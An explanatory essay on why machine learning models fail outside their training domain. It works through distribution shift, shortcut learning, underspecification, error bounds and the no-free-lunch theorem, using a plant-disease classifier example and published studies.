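# Why machine learning systems fail outside their training domain, and what it takes to redeploy them

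## What does it mean to say that a learning system is brittle?

People in the field call a machine learning model brittle when it works well in the setting that supplied its training examples but badly in a similar one. Machine learning models get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. A setting with its own data and tasks, such as one hospital, one city or one kind of software, is called a domain. Models that change domain often need new data, new training and engineers' time before they are useful again.

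Suppose a company builds a crop-disease classifier, a model that takes a photograph of a leaf and returns the name of a disease or the word "healthy". The company trains it on pictures from one farm and then sells it to another with different soil, other plant varieties and a cheaper camera. Plant researchers have run versions of this experiment for ten years, so most of the argument can use real figures.

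### What the held-out test measures

Developers begin with photographs that experts have labelled with the right diagnosis. They set some aside at random, often a fifth, and train the model on the rest. The model predicts a label for each training photograph, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, over many passes. The developers then test the finished model on the photographs they set aside. The main purpose of this test is to catch a model that has only memorised its training photographs, because it would do badly on the others.

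Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, followed this procedure with 54,306 photographs from PlantVillage, a public collection of single leaves on plain backgrounds. Their best network identified both crop and disease correctly, out of 38 possible pairs, for 99.35% of the held-out leaves. They then gathered 121 pictures from other sources, such as agricultural extension services. Another of their networks, which had scored 99.25% on its own held-out leaves, got 31.4% of these pictures right. Random guessing would get 2.6%, so the network had learned something about plant disease, but far less than its test score suggested. Memorisation does not explain the gap, because a network trained on only a fifth of the collection still got 98.2% of the rest right.

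The source of the pictures had changed. The training distribution is the population of examples, with their frequencies, from which a system's training data came. A random split takes both the training set and the test set from this population, so the test score estimates how the model will do on more examples from it. The score applies to the second farm only if that farm's leaves, in effect, come from the same population. Textbooks state this as the assumption that training data and future data are independent and identically distributed. "This is never true in the real world," Sara Beery told her students in a 2024 lecture at MIT, because seasons, cameras and the things they photograph keep changing. She asks that the claim match the test. For example, someone who has tested a recogniser of individual macaques in one national park, and has checked it over time, can make claims about how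 well it works on macaques in that park.

Random splits also inflate a model's scores because photographs from one field share a plant variety, a background, a camera and a way in which symptoms appear, so very similar pictures end up on both sides of the split. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of over 220,000 field photographs in which classifiers had macro F1 scores between 98.2% and 99.5% when training and test pictures came from the same field. When the test pictures came from other fields, the scores ranged from 49.6% to 87.6%. (F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it catches. Macro F1 averages this over all diseases, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.) External validation tests a finished model on data from a site that supplied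 none of its training data, and it is the only kind of test directly relevant to selling the model to the second farm.

Specialised classifiers still show this gap in 2026. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) reports a PlantVillage model whose F1 falls from 98.91% to 11.46% on PlantDoc, a collection of field photographs. Part of that 87-point fall occurs because PlantDoc is harder. A model trained on PlantDoc reaches only 57.37% there, so the loss from training elsewhere is closer to 46 points, although PlantDoc is about a tenth the size of PlantVillage, which puts the model trained on it at a disadvantage. *AgriPath* (2026) reports a larger gap, with networks trained only on laboratory images scoring below 7 in the field and networks trained on field images reaching up to 78.8. A raw drop in score combines the difficulty of the new domain with the effect of not having trained on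 it, and few papers separate the two.

### Three ways the second farm can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use. Write *x* for the photograph and *y* for the correct diagnosis. The joint distribution of the two, which says how often each photograph comes with each diagnosis, factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

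The three standard kinds of shift correspond to different factors changing while another stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. The second farm's leaves sit against red soil and the camera blurs them, but an expert looking at any given photograph would still name the same disease. The shift hurts the model because it has learned only an approximation of p(y | x). Training made that approximation accurate where examples were plentiful, and photographs with red soil fall outside that region. Inputs or tasks that the training distribution covers very thinly or not at all are called out-of-distribution. Often the approximation also relies on a shortcut feature, a cue such as the background that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

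Under label shift, the frequency of each answer, p(y), changes while the look of each disease, p(x | y), stays the same. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, recommends treating diagnosis as label shift because diseases cause symptoms. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of diseased leaves and clears 95% of healthy ones on both farms. On the first farm, half the leaves are diseased, and 95 of every 100 alarms are right. On the second, only 2% of leaves are diseased. Among 1,000 leaves there, the classifier flags 19 of the 20 diseased ones and 49 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 28% of its alarms are right, although its accuracy is still 95%. The correction is simple if the grower knows roughly how common each disease is. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, *distribution shift*, give each answer a weight equal to its new frequency divided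 by its old one. If the model's outputs are sound probabilities, multiplying them by these weights and rescaling them to sum to one corrects them without retraining.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between input and answer. For example, the second farm might sell to a buyer who tolerates light mildew, so its agronomist writes "healthy" for leaves that the first farm's agronomist would have marked as diseased. The same photograph now has a different correct label. Reweighting the old examples cannot help when their labels are wrong for the new farm, so somebody has to supply new ones.

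1Cademy's *Distribution Shift*, a study note based on the same textbook, explains that learning a classifier that works on both distributions is impossible if nothing links them. For example, a second farm's photographs could look exactly like the first farm's, but its agronomist might have swapped the names of two diseases. The unlabelled photographs would not reveal the swap. Every method for coping with a new domain therefore relies on some assumption about what stayed the same.

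Real deployments combine different kinds of domain shift. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 1,366 peach leaves from public photographs, then took the networks to a commercial orchard in Murcia, Spain. The camera, light and trees were new to the networks, and the frequency of each kind of damage also changed. Torn or scratched leaves made up 4% of the public set and 24% of the 180 orchard leaves, while two of the six kinds of damage, bacterial spot and mites, were absent from the orchard leaves.

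### Two claims in one word

Eric Davis, a scientist at the software firm Galois, gives a typical definition in *Smashing the Brittleness of Machine Learning*, an article published by AFCEA, an American defence-electronics association. A brittle system looks competent on one problem but "tends to collapse wholly and be unusable" on a slightly different one. Davis adds that the system must then be rebuilt for the new place, and that the first investment yields little general knowledge. His example is a set of models for studying lead poisoning in Chicago, which proved very hard to move to Cincinnati, Washington or Pittsburgh.

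Calling a learning system brittle can involve two claims, that its performance drops in a new domain and that restoring that performance is expensive. The second concerns redeployment cost, meaning the data, engineering, testing and upkeep needed to make a system work in a new domain. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines brittleness by the drop alone, then adds that people must make the repairs by watching dashboards, retraining models and noticing patterns in the errors, and that this work is slow and expensive. This is often true, but it does not follow from the definition.

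A system can fail badly in a new setting and still recover much of its performance with little work. Nogami and colleagues trained a cucumber disease classifier on one set of fields and tested it on others, where its F1 score for bacterial spot was 1.7%. They then gave it ten labelled photographs per disease from the new fields and retrained only its last layer, and the score rose to 77.0%. This is a light form of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The photographs could be taken in an afternoon if the disease was in season. Across all the cucumber classes, the average score rose from 47.7% to 68.4%, or to 77.2% with the researchers' own training method, which is still well below the 98% reached in same-field tests.

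Papers rarely report the opposite case, in which a small drop in performance is hard to repair. Suppose the classifier loses only two points on the second farm, all of them on one virus that growers there see a few times a year and only a laboratory can confirm. Removing that drop could take several seasons. There are signs of this problem in real data. With ten pictures per disease, Nogami and colleagues raised the score for tomato mosaic virus from 3.6% to at most 42.4%. The Murcia orchard had no mites when the photographers came, so nobody could have tested that season how the peach networks would handle them there.

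Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues tested 14 networks, which differed in how much their performance dropped and how much of it they recovered. The figures are macro F1 scores, and the last column gives each network's best score from three kinds of fine-tuning on fewer than 150 leaves from the orchard.

| Network | Public leaves | Orchard, on arrival | Orchard, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.853 |
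| MobileNetV3Large | 0.764 | 0.392 | 0.922 |
| EfficientNetB5 with attention | 0.849 | 0.548 | 0.823 |
| VGG19 | 0.789 | 0.518 | 0.499 |

EfficientNetB3's score did not fall when it was moved from public leaf images to the orchard. MobileNetV3Large lost half its score, but after training on the new leaves it scored higher than it had originally. VGG19 lost a third, and training on the new leaves did not help. EfficientNetB5 with an attention module (a component that re-weights the features the network extracts from an image) did best on the public images but was far from the best in the orchard. After comparing networks with and without such modules, the researchers concluded that attention improves adaptability, the ability to recover through training on new data, but not robustness, the ability to maintain performance without that training.

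I would not rely on any single row. The orchard test used about 37 leaves, only one or two of them with insect damage, and that class makes up a quarter of the macro average, so one leaf can change a score a lot. The first column also averages over six kinds of damage, while the others average over four. Still, 12 of the 14 networks scored lower on the orchard test, with an average drop of 0.21 across all 14, and 11 of the 14 improved with fine-tuning. Even finding out that EfficientNetB3 did well required photographing and labelling leaves from the orchard.

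Much of the field's vocabulary describes ways to change one of these two quantities. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on the performance or learning of another. Training on a fifth of PlantVillage, Mohanty and colleagues got 98.2% from a network already trained on other photographs and 94.3% from the same design trained from scratch. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, so it determines how many leaves the second farm must label. It depends partly on inductive bias, the assumptions built into an architecture or training method that make a learner favor some solutions over others. The networks in the table are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image, so what they learn about a lesion in one corner also applies in the others.

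A foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many uses, may work in a new domain, such as a new farm, without any training examples from it. This is called zero-shot use. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) tried it on field photographs with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and found it promising. In-context learning adapts a model through its input, without changing its weights. For example, a grower can include a few labelled leaf photographs before the new one. The model's harness, the software that feeds it information, gives it tools and manages its memory, may also need work at each new farm. Some recent models are also trained by trial and reward in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces or problems with tasks and an automatic grader.

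### A complaint about hand-written rules

The word "brittle" is older than any of these systems. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy applied it to expert systems, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge, mostly as hand-written rules. He called them brittle because they "are difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and usually do not recognise their own limitations. Both problems differ from a fall in accuracy. The first is close to what redeployment cost means here, and the second concerns whether a system gives any warning.

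McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked about the patient, the symptoms and the laboratory results, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. In its intended use it did as well as experts in bacterial disease. But if a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it prescribed two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. Legionnaires' disease was missing because doctors came to understand it only after MYCIN was finished, so somebody would have had to add it. When a user entered the name of a bacterium that was not in the program, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". By contrast, a leaf classifier with 38 labels must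 assign every photograph to one of them, unless its developers add a way to decline.

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed in "Escaping Brittleness" (1986) to cure brittleness by letting the system learn its rules. *Adaptive Computation*, a *Communications of the ACM* survey of his work, describes the mechanism. Holland's classifier system holds a population of if-then rules that compete to act. Rules that lead to reward gain strength and pass part of the gain back to the earlier rules that set up the success. A genetic algorithm recombines good rules into new ones. Strong old rules prevail in familiar situations, while new rules have a chance to act in unfamiliar ones.

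*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) calls brittleness a well-known failing of the expert systems of the 1980s and says it applies equally to systems trained on large amounts of data. Mohanty and colleagues recommend deep learning because it spares researchers from designing visual features by hand, a tedious task they had to revisit whenever the problem or the dataset changed much. Yet the same paper reports that the accuracy of its deep learning model fell to 31.4% on images taken under conditions different from those in training.

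Holland's proposal differed somewhat from what the field adopted, however. He held that adaptation has to be continual, and his rules kept changing in use. The leaf classifiers stop learning when their developers stop training them, so on the second farm they stay the same until someone changes them. It is hard to say whether Holland's systems would have coped better there. Researchers applied them to poker, gas pipelines and a model of the stock market, but other forms of reinforcement learning have since become more popular for practical work.

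## Why can a model pass its tests and still fail on data from elsewhere?

Training lowers a model's average error on the examples it receives, so the model can learn to use anything in those examples that helps lower the error. Training does not separate the signs of a disease from the circumstances of the photograph, and often cannot when all the photographs come from one farm.

### A cue that is right 95% of the time

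Suppose workers on the first farm photograph sick-looking leaves on a grey sorting table, but photograph most healthy leaves on the plant. Labelling leaves on grey backgrounds "diseased" and those on green backgrounds "healthy" would then be correct for 95% of photographs. Labelling by spots on the leaf would be correct for only 85%, because early infections show no spots and dust can look like them. On the second farm, spots would still give the correct label for 85% of photographs, but the workers use their table differently, so the background would give it for only 40%.

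To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that half the leaves on each farm are diseased, that each cue is wrong equally often on diseased and healthy leaves, and that the two cues err independently. Then 10,000 photographs from each farm divide up as follows.

| | First farm | Second farm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 8,075 | 3,400 |
| Only the background right | 1,425 | 600 |
| Only the spots right | 425 | 5,100 |
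| Both cues wrong | 75 | 900 |

A model can use both cues, but which one it follows matters only when they point to different answers. On the first farm that happens in 1,850 photographs, and the background is right in 1,425 of them. The rule with the lowest error therefore always follows the background and gets 95% of all the photographs right, while a rule that follows the spots gets 85%. The held-out photographs come from the same farm in the same proportions, so the test ranks the two rules in the same order. A larger test set would only measure the ten-point difference more precisely.

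On the second farm, the background rule is right 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the spots rule is still right 85% of the time. The model is also overconfident there. When the two cues agree on the first farm, they are right 99% of the time, so a well-fitted model gives its answer a probability of 99%. On the second farm, such answers are right 79% of the time.

The difference between the farms is a covariate shift for whole photographs, because p(y | x), the probability of disease given the photograph, stays the same. But the probability of disease given only the two cues, background and spots, changes. When the background is grey and the leaf has no spots, the leaf is diseased 77% of the time on the first farm and 11% of the time on the second. So although the growers see only a different background, a model that relies only on these cues faces a concept shift.

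More photographs from the first farm would never change the outcome, but photographs from the second farm would once they made up about 18% of the training set. At that point, when the spots and the background indicate different labels, the spots would be correct more often.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts as decision rules that work on both the training examples and held-out test examples, but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. An overfitted rule already fails on the held-out examples, while the intended rule works on all three kinds of data. In their demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures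 with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by position.

A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same filters to every part of the image. Inductive bias determines which shortcuts are easy to learn. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, so they classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. The usual measure of error in classification also encourages shortcuts, because it drives little further learning once a network has found one simple cue that works. Bigger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues also point out. Most cows stand on grass, so a million more photographs of cows will mostly show them on grass too.

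A model can learn a shortcut even when the real feature would be enough on its own. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied simple linear classifiers on tasks so easy that one would expect them to succeed. The classifiers still used the misleading cue, which the paper attributes to the geometric and statistical skews that such a cue produces in the training data. Finding a more reliable sign of disease would therefore help the leaf classifier, but it wouldn't guarantee that the classifier ignores the table.

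It is harder to say how often shortcuts cause failures in practice. Geirhos and colleagues collected failures that other researchers had found, and they recommend tests that most current models do poorly on. These tests expose shortcuts well, but their failure rates are not estimates of how often deployed models fail.

### Equal scores, different models

If the background were 85% reliable on the first farm instead of 95%, it would be as reliable there as the spots. A model that follows the background would then score 85% on that farm, as would one that follows the spots and one that picks a cue at random whenever the two disagree. On the second farm, these models would score 40%, 85% and 62.5% respectively. Nothing in the first farm's data favours any of them, so chance during training would determine which one the company sells.

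D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same held-out score. They distinguish this from structural failure, where a misleading cue scores better in the training domain than the rule people want, as in the 95% example. Structural failure should give every identically trained model the same defect, while underspecification gives them different ones.

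Models much simpler than neural networks can have the same problem, as D'Amour and colleagues illustrate with the standard textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 fit the early counts equally well, because both give growth of 0.2 per day. But the model forecasts that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak with the first pair of values, and 15% with the second. Only outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious, can show which pair is right.

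Researchers trained one network design 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so scores varied over twenty times as much from seed to seed. A network's score on the clean photographs barely predicted its score on the altered ones.

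Still, pixelation lowered the scores of all 50 networks by about 56 points, and changing the seed shifted the result by only a few points. Most of the drop was common to every network, and underspecification accounts for the variation around it. The evidence from genetics is more striking. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so the models could use different members of each cluster and perform about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Their performance varied far more on non-British participants, and the rank correlation between their results on the two groups was only 0.135.

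Retraining is therefore a risk for the seller of a leaf classifier. Even with the same code and the same photographs, the new version can get the same test score as the old one and do much worse on the second farm.

### A bound on the error in the new domain

Mathematicians have asked what a developer can guarantee about the second farm from data on the first. Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the best-known answer in 2010. Write ε_S(h) for the error of a rule h on the source domain, where the training data came from, and ε_T(h) for its error on the target domain, where people will use it. For every rule h in the set that the learner can choose from,

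ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The held-out test estimates the source error ε_S(h). The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the available rules behave on the two domains. Any two rules disagree on some percentage of each farm's photographs, and half the divergence is the largest gap between the two farms' percentages over all pairs of rules. In the 95% example, the background rule and the spots rule disagree on 18.5% of the first farm's photographs and 57% of the second's, so half the divergence is 38.5 points. Computing the divergence requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the two domains that any single available rule achieves. Here the spots rule achieves it, with 15 + 15 = 30 points.

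The bound follows from three inequalities. First, the target error of h is at most the target error of the best joint rule plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on the target. Second, that rate is at most the rate at which they disagree on the source plus half the divergence. Third, their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors, because two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

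The background rule has an error bound of 5 + 38.5 + 30 = 73.5% on the second farm, where its actual error is 60%. The spots rule has a bound of 15 + 38.5 + 30 = 83.5% and an actual error of 15%. The spots rule therefore has the worse guarantee, even though it works better on the second farm. The divergence and λ are the same for every rule in the set, so the bound always ranks rules by their error on the first farm, as the held-out test does.

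Computing λ also requires labels from the target domain. In the earlier case of the swapped disease names, if every leaf has one of the two diseases, the divergence is zero. But every rule that is right on one farm is wrong on the other, so λ is 100% and the bound is useless. If a large network can tell the farms apart, its possible rules include pairs that agree on nearly everything from the first farm and on nearly nothing from the second. The divergence then approaches its maximum and the bound exceeds 100%, even if the model works well on the second farm. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) objects that bounds of this type limit how much accuracy can differ between the two domains but describe no trend within those wide limits.

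The bound nevertheless suggests reducing the divergence by building the model on features that have the same distribution in both domains. In the example, a model that uses only the spots has a divergence of zero, but so does one that uses only the background, because half of each farm's photographs have a grey background. A method that minimises source error plus divergence chooses the background model, whose total is 5 points, over the spots model, whose total is 15. But λ is 65 points for the background model and 30 for the spots model, and this difference can't be detected from the second farm's unlabelled photographs.

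### Do special training methods help?

Developers who have labelled data from several farms are better placed, because they can see which cues work on all of them. Training on several domains to do well on an unseen one is called domain generalization, and by 2020 researchers had published dozens of algorithms for it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven collections of images. One of them, PACS, shows the same seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers hid one domain, trained on the others, tested on the hidden one, and repeated this for each domain. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training, which minimises average error over all the pooled examples, with eight special methods. Some of these methods match the distribution of features across domains,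 some give more weight to the domains with the largest errors, and one looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain.

Ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven collections. It averaged 85.7% on PACS, where the best earlier result was 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home, a collection of household and office objects, where the best had been 65.5%. Part of this gain comes from using a larger network than most earlier papers had used and from randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images. But the special methods had the same advantages in DomainBed and did not outperform ordinary training.

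Much of the apparent progress may have come from how researchers chose their methods' settings. Every method has settings, such as how strongly to match features, and without data from the hidden domain researchers cannot tell directly which values work best there. Some earlier papers did not explain how the settings were chosen, so the researchers may have looked at the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm with no stated way of choosing its settings is incomplete, since the choice depends on the same kind of guess about what will stay constant. Later studies have not overturned the result. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several which suggest that no special method consistently beats ordinary training.

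### Predicting performance elsewhere from the score at home

If special methods add little, perhaps developers should just pick the model with the best ordinary test score. Miller and colleagues found considerable support for this. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on data from its training domain against its accuracy on shifted data. They scaled both axes with the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the step from 98% to 99% about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. On these axes the models fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 classifiers of small photographs tested on a newly collected set, and for 98.4% among 162 classifiers of satellite images tested on later years. More training data,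 longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

A model on the line can still lose a lot of accuracy, because the line usually lies well below the one where the two accuracies are equal. Models on the line rank in the same order on both datasets, but in the leaf example the order reverses. Suppose the models differ only in how often they follow the background when the cues disagree. A model that does so in a share *q* of those cases scores 85 + 10*q* percent on the first farm and 85 − 45*q* percent on the second, so each point gained on the first farm lowers accuracy on the second by 4.5 points. Because most benchmarks show a rising line, many researchers concluded that harmful shortcuts of this kind are uncommon in practice.

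Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to the line. On Camelyon17, where a model looks for tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals that supplied the training data ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on another hospital. The models on the nearly perfect line differed by tens of points at home, while the 50 ImageNet networks differed by only a fraction of a point. This explains why home scores predicted performance elsewhere for the first group but not the second. A test score is a reason to prefer a 90% model to a 70% one, but it is of little use for choosing between two models at 95%.

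Higher accuracy in the training domain can also go with lower accuracy elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, inputs that carry no useful information about the answer, can be enough to cause this.

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for the same reversal inside benchmarks where the overall line rises. Their method, OODSelect, takes hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same source data and records which examples from the new domain each model gets right. It then searches for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy on the source domain. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, instead of including or excluding it, and adjusts the weights in small steps.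 The researchers then measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search.

They counted a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset they found for each collection.

| Collection and task | Examples in the new domain | Largest subset with a reversal | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 1,800 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 710 |
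| Camelyon17, hospital 5: tumours | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 944 |
| VLCS: five kinds of object | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4: tumours | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 944 |
| Terra Incognita: wild animals | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 2,980 |
| PACS: seven kinds of object | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 2,804 |

Terra Incognita consists of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and the new domain is a camera at a location missing from the training data. The correlation between accuracy in the training domain and accuracy in the new one was 0.89 over all the pictures, but −0.77 on 1,000 selected ones. The selected pictures included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out tended to resemble the training data, showing, for example, a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

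A search through this many examples might find a reversal by luck, so the researchers took several precautions. The result held when the search used one family of architectures and the test used another, although the correlations changed in strength. Random subsets of the examples still showed a positive correlation. The reversals are therefore probably real, and difficulty alone doesn't explain them, because the correlation was near zero on the examples that most models got wrong.

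How much they matter is less clear. In the MIT EECS press release *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the paper's co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages are the shares in the table, as rounded in the paper. But the paper measured a tendency across many models and did not test whether the top model came last. A correlation of −0.3 means that accuracy on data from the training domain accounts for 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset, so the top model in the training domain could rank in the middle on the subset.

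The X-ray result is stronger, with a correlation of −0.60 on the selected 77% of images and 0.86 on the whole set. For overall accuracy to rise while accuracy on three quarters of the images falls, accuracy on the remaining quarter must rise at least roughly three times as steeply, so the losses on the large subset are probably small compared with the gains on the small one. Those losses may still affect particular patients, since models with better overall performance did worse on people with an enlarged central chest area or conditions of the lining around the lungs. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their main claim between the preprint's abstract, which calls the rising line "often an artifact" of pooling different examples, and the published abstract, which says it "can be an artifact".

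Finding such a subset requires labels from the new domain, which a company usually lacks before it has sold anything there. Several methods try to estimate accuracy without them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer, which it found also tends to follow a line when the data shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such methods, reports that agreement ranked models almost correctly on two shifted collections, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926. The method can fail when all the models share a shortcut. Two classifiers that both rely on the background agree on every photograph from the second farm and are both wrong on 60% of them.

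*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) examines whether a network's internal representations can predict its failures on new data. The researchers trained many networks on small photographs in ten classes until all had at least 88% test accuracy. They then fitted a new final layer to a different set of classes and tested the networks on those. The usual measures taken on the original data predicted the new results only weakly, while some measures of how each network arranges its examples internally predicted failures better. Because the final layer was refitted, the result concerns how well a network recovers after some retraining and does not show how much accuracy it would lose without any.

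A model that fails on unfamiliar data would do less harm if it flagged that data. McCarthy's other complaint about expert systems was that they didn't do this. Higher test scores do not reliably make models better at it either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ImageNet models, each with a range of methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the score of a standard network with standard training, and then got worse as accuracy rose further.

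## Why has each domain needed its own data, training setup and architecture?

For most of the field's history, developers entering a new domain started again with new data, a new training procedure and often a new network architecture. A common defence of this practice is the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often take the theorem to show that no general-purpose learning algorithm exists, so researchers should concentrate on specific domains. The theorem is sound, but that conclusion depends on a further assumption that is almost certainly false.

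### An average over every possible problem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows that all learning algorithms have the same average error on examples outside the training data if every possible problem counts equally.

If a leaf has only three yes-or-no features (spots, yellowing and curling), there are eight kinds of leaf. Suppose a grower has labelled five kinds "healthy" or "diseased", and a model must label the other three. The true labels of those three could be any of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Whatever the model predicts, it gets all three right under one combination, two right under three, one right under three, and none right under one. Its average across the eight combinations is 1.5 out of three, the same as tossing a coin. A model that extends the pattern in the five labelled kinds has the same average as one that predicts the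 exact opposite.

In symbols, let *d* be the training data, *f* the true rule that assigns labels, and A and B any two algorithms. If all rules *f* are equally likely, then

E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B)

Choosing an algorithm by its held-out score does not change this. On this average, a developer who tries ten algorithms and keeps the one with the worst held-out score does as well as one who keeps the best.

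Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, puts more weight on the formula behind the theorem. In simplified form, an algorithm's expected performance is a sum over all possible rules:

performance(A) = Σ P(f | d) · score(A, f)

P(f | d) is the probability of the rule *f* given the training data *d*, and score(A, f) is how well the algorithm *A* does if *f* is true. An algorithm performs well when it scores high on the likely rules. The data alone cannot guarantee this, so every successful learner depends on some assumption about the world.

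The theorem would rule out one method for all domains only if all rules occurred equally often in the world. Wolpert used the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and does not claim that it describes the world. He also warns people who dismiss the theorem on these grounds that showing real problems are unevenly distributed does not show which algorithm suits those problems.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure in data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost no possible dataset has a program much shorter than itself. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program that is ten or more bits shorter. Real datasets, however, compress well, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules. The researchers turned tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising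 clicks into images, with one pixel per column, and trained a small image network on them. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special connection, so the network's assumptions about images were wrong, yet it performed well. They attribute this to its general bias towards simplicity.

The preference for simpler rules is itself an assumption about which rules are likely, as Wolpert would point out, but evidence from many domains supports it. It can explain why one method learns in many domains, but it gives much less reason to expect a model trained in one domain to work in another. For example, a model trained to detect early blight may learn that a grey background means disease, because that rule is simpler than any good description of the blight.

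Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, offer another way to reconcile the theorem with practice. They argue that many standard algorithms take as input both data and a model, which the user picks for the application and which contains the assumptions. The algorithm can then be general while the model changes from domain to domain, which is roughly how people worked for decades.

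### What convolution assumes

Convolution shows how an inductive bias saves data. Suppose a network layer computes one number for each position in a black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels. If every output can depend on every pixel, the layer has 10,000 × 10,000 weights, or 100 million. A convolutional layer slides one small filter, say 3 by 3 pixels, over the whole photograph, so it has nine weights per filter.

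This saving depends partly on locality, the assumption that nearby pixels matter most to each other, at least in the early layers. It also depends on translation equivariance, which means that when an object such as a lesion moves within the image, the filter's responses move with it and otherwise stay the same. Later layers that pool these responses over the whole image can then still recognise the lesion. A network without this restriction could learn to do the same, but it would need examples of lesions all over the image.

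The assumption fits some domains better than others. In Go, players place stones on a grid, and the rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on which points are adjacent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) points out that this matches the structure of a convolutional network. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) match it less well. In chess, for example, a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can cross the board in one move.

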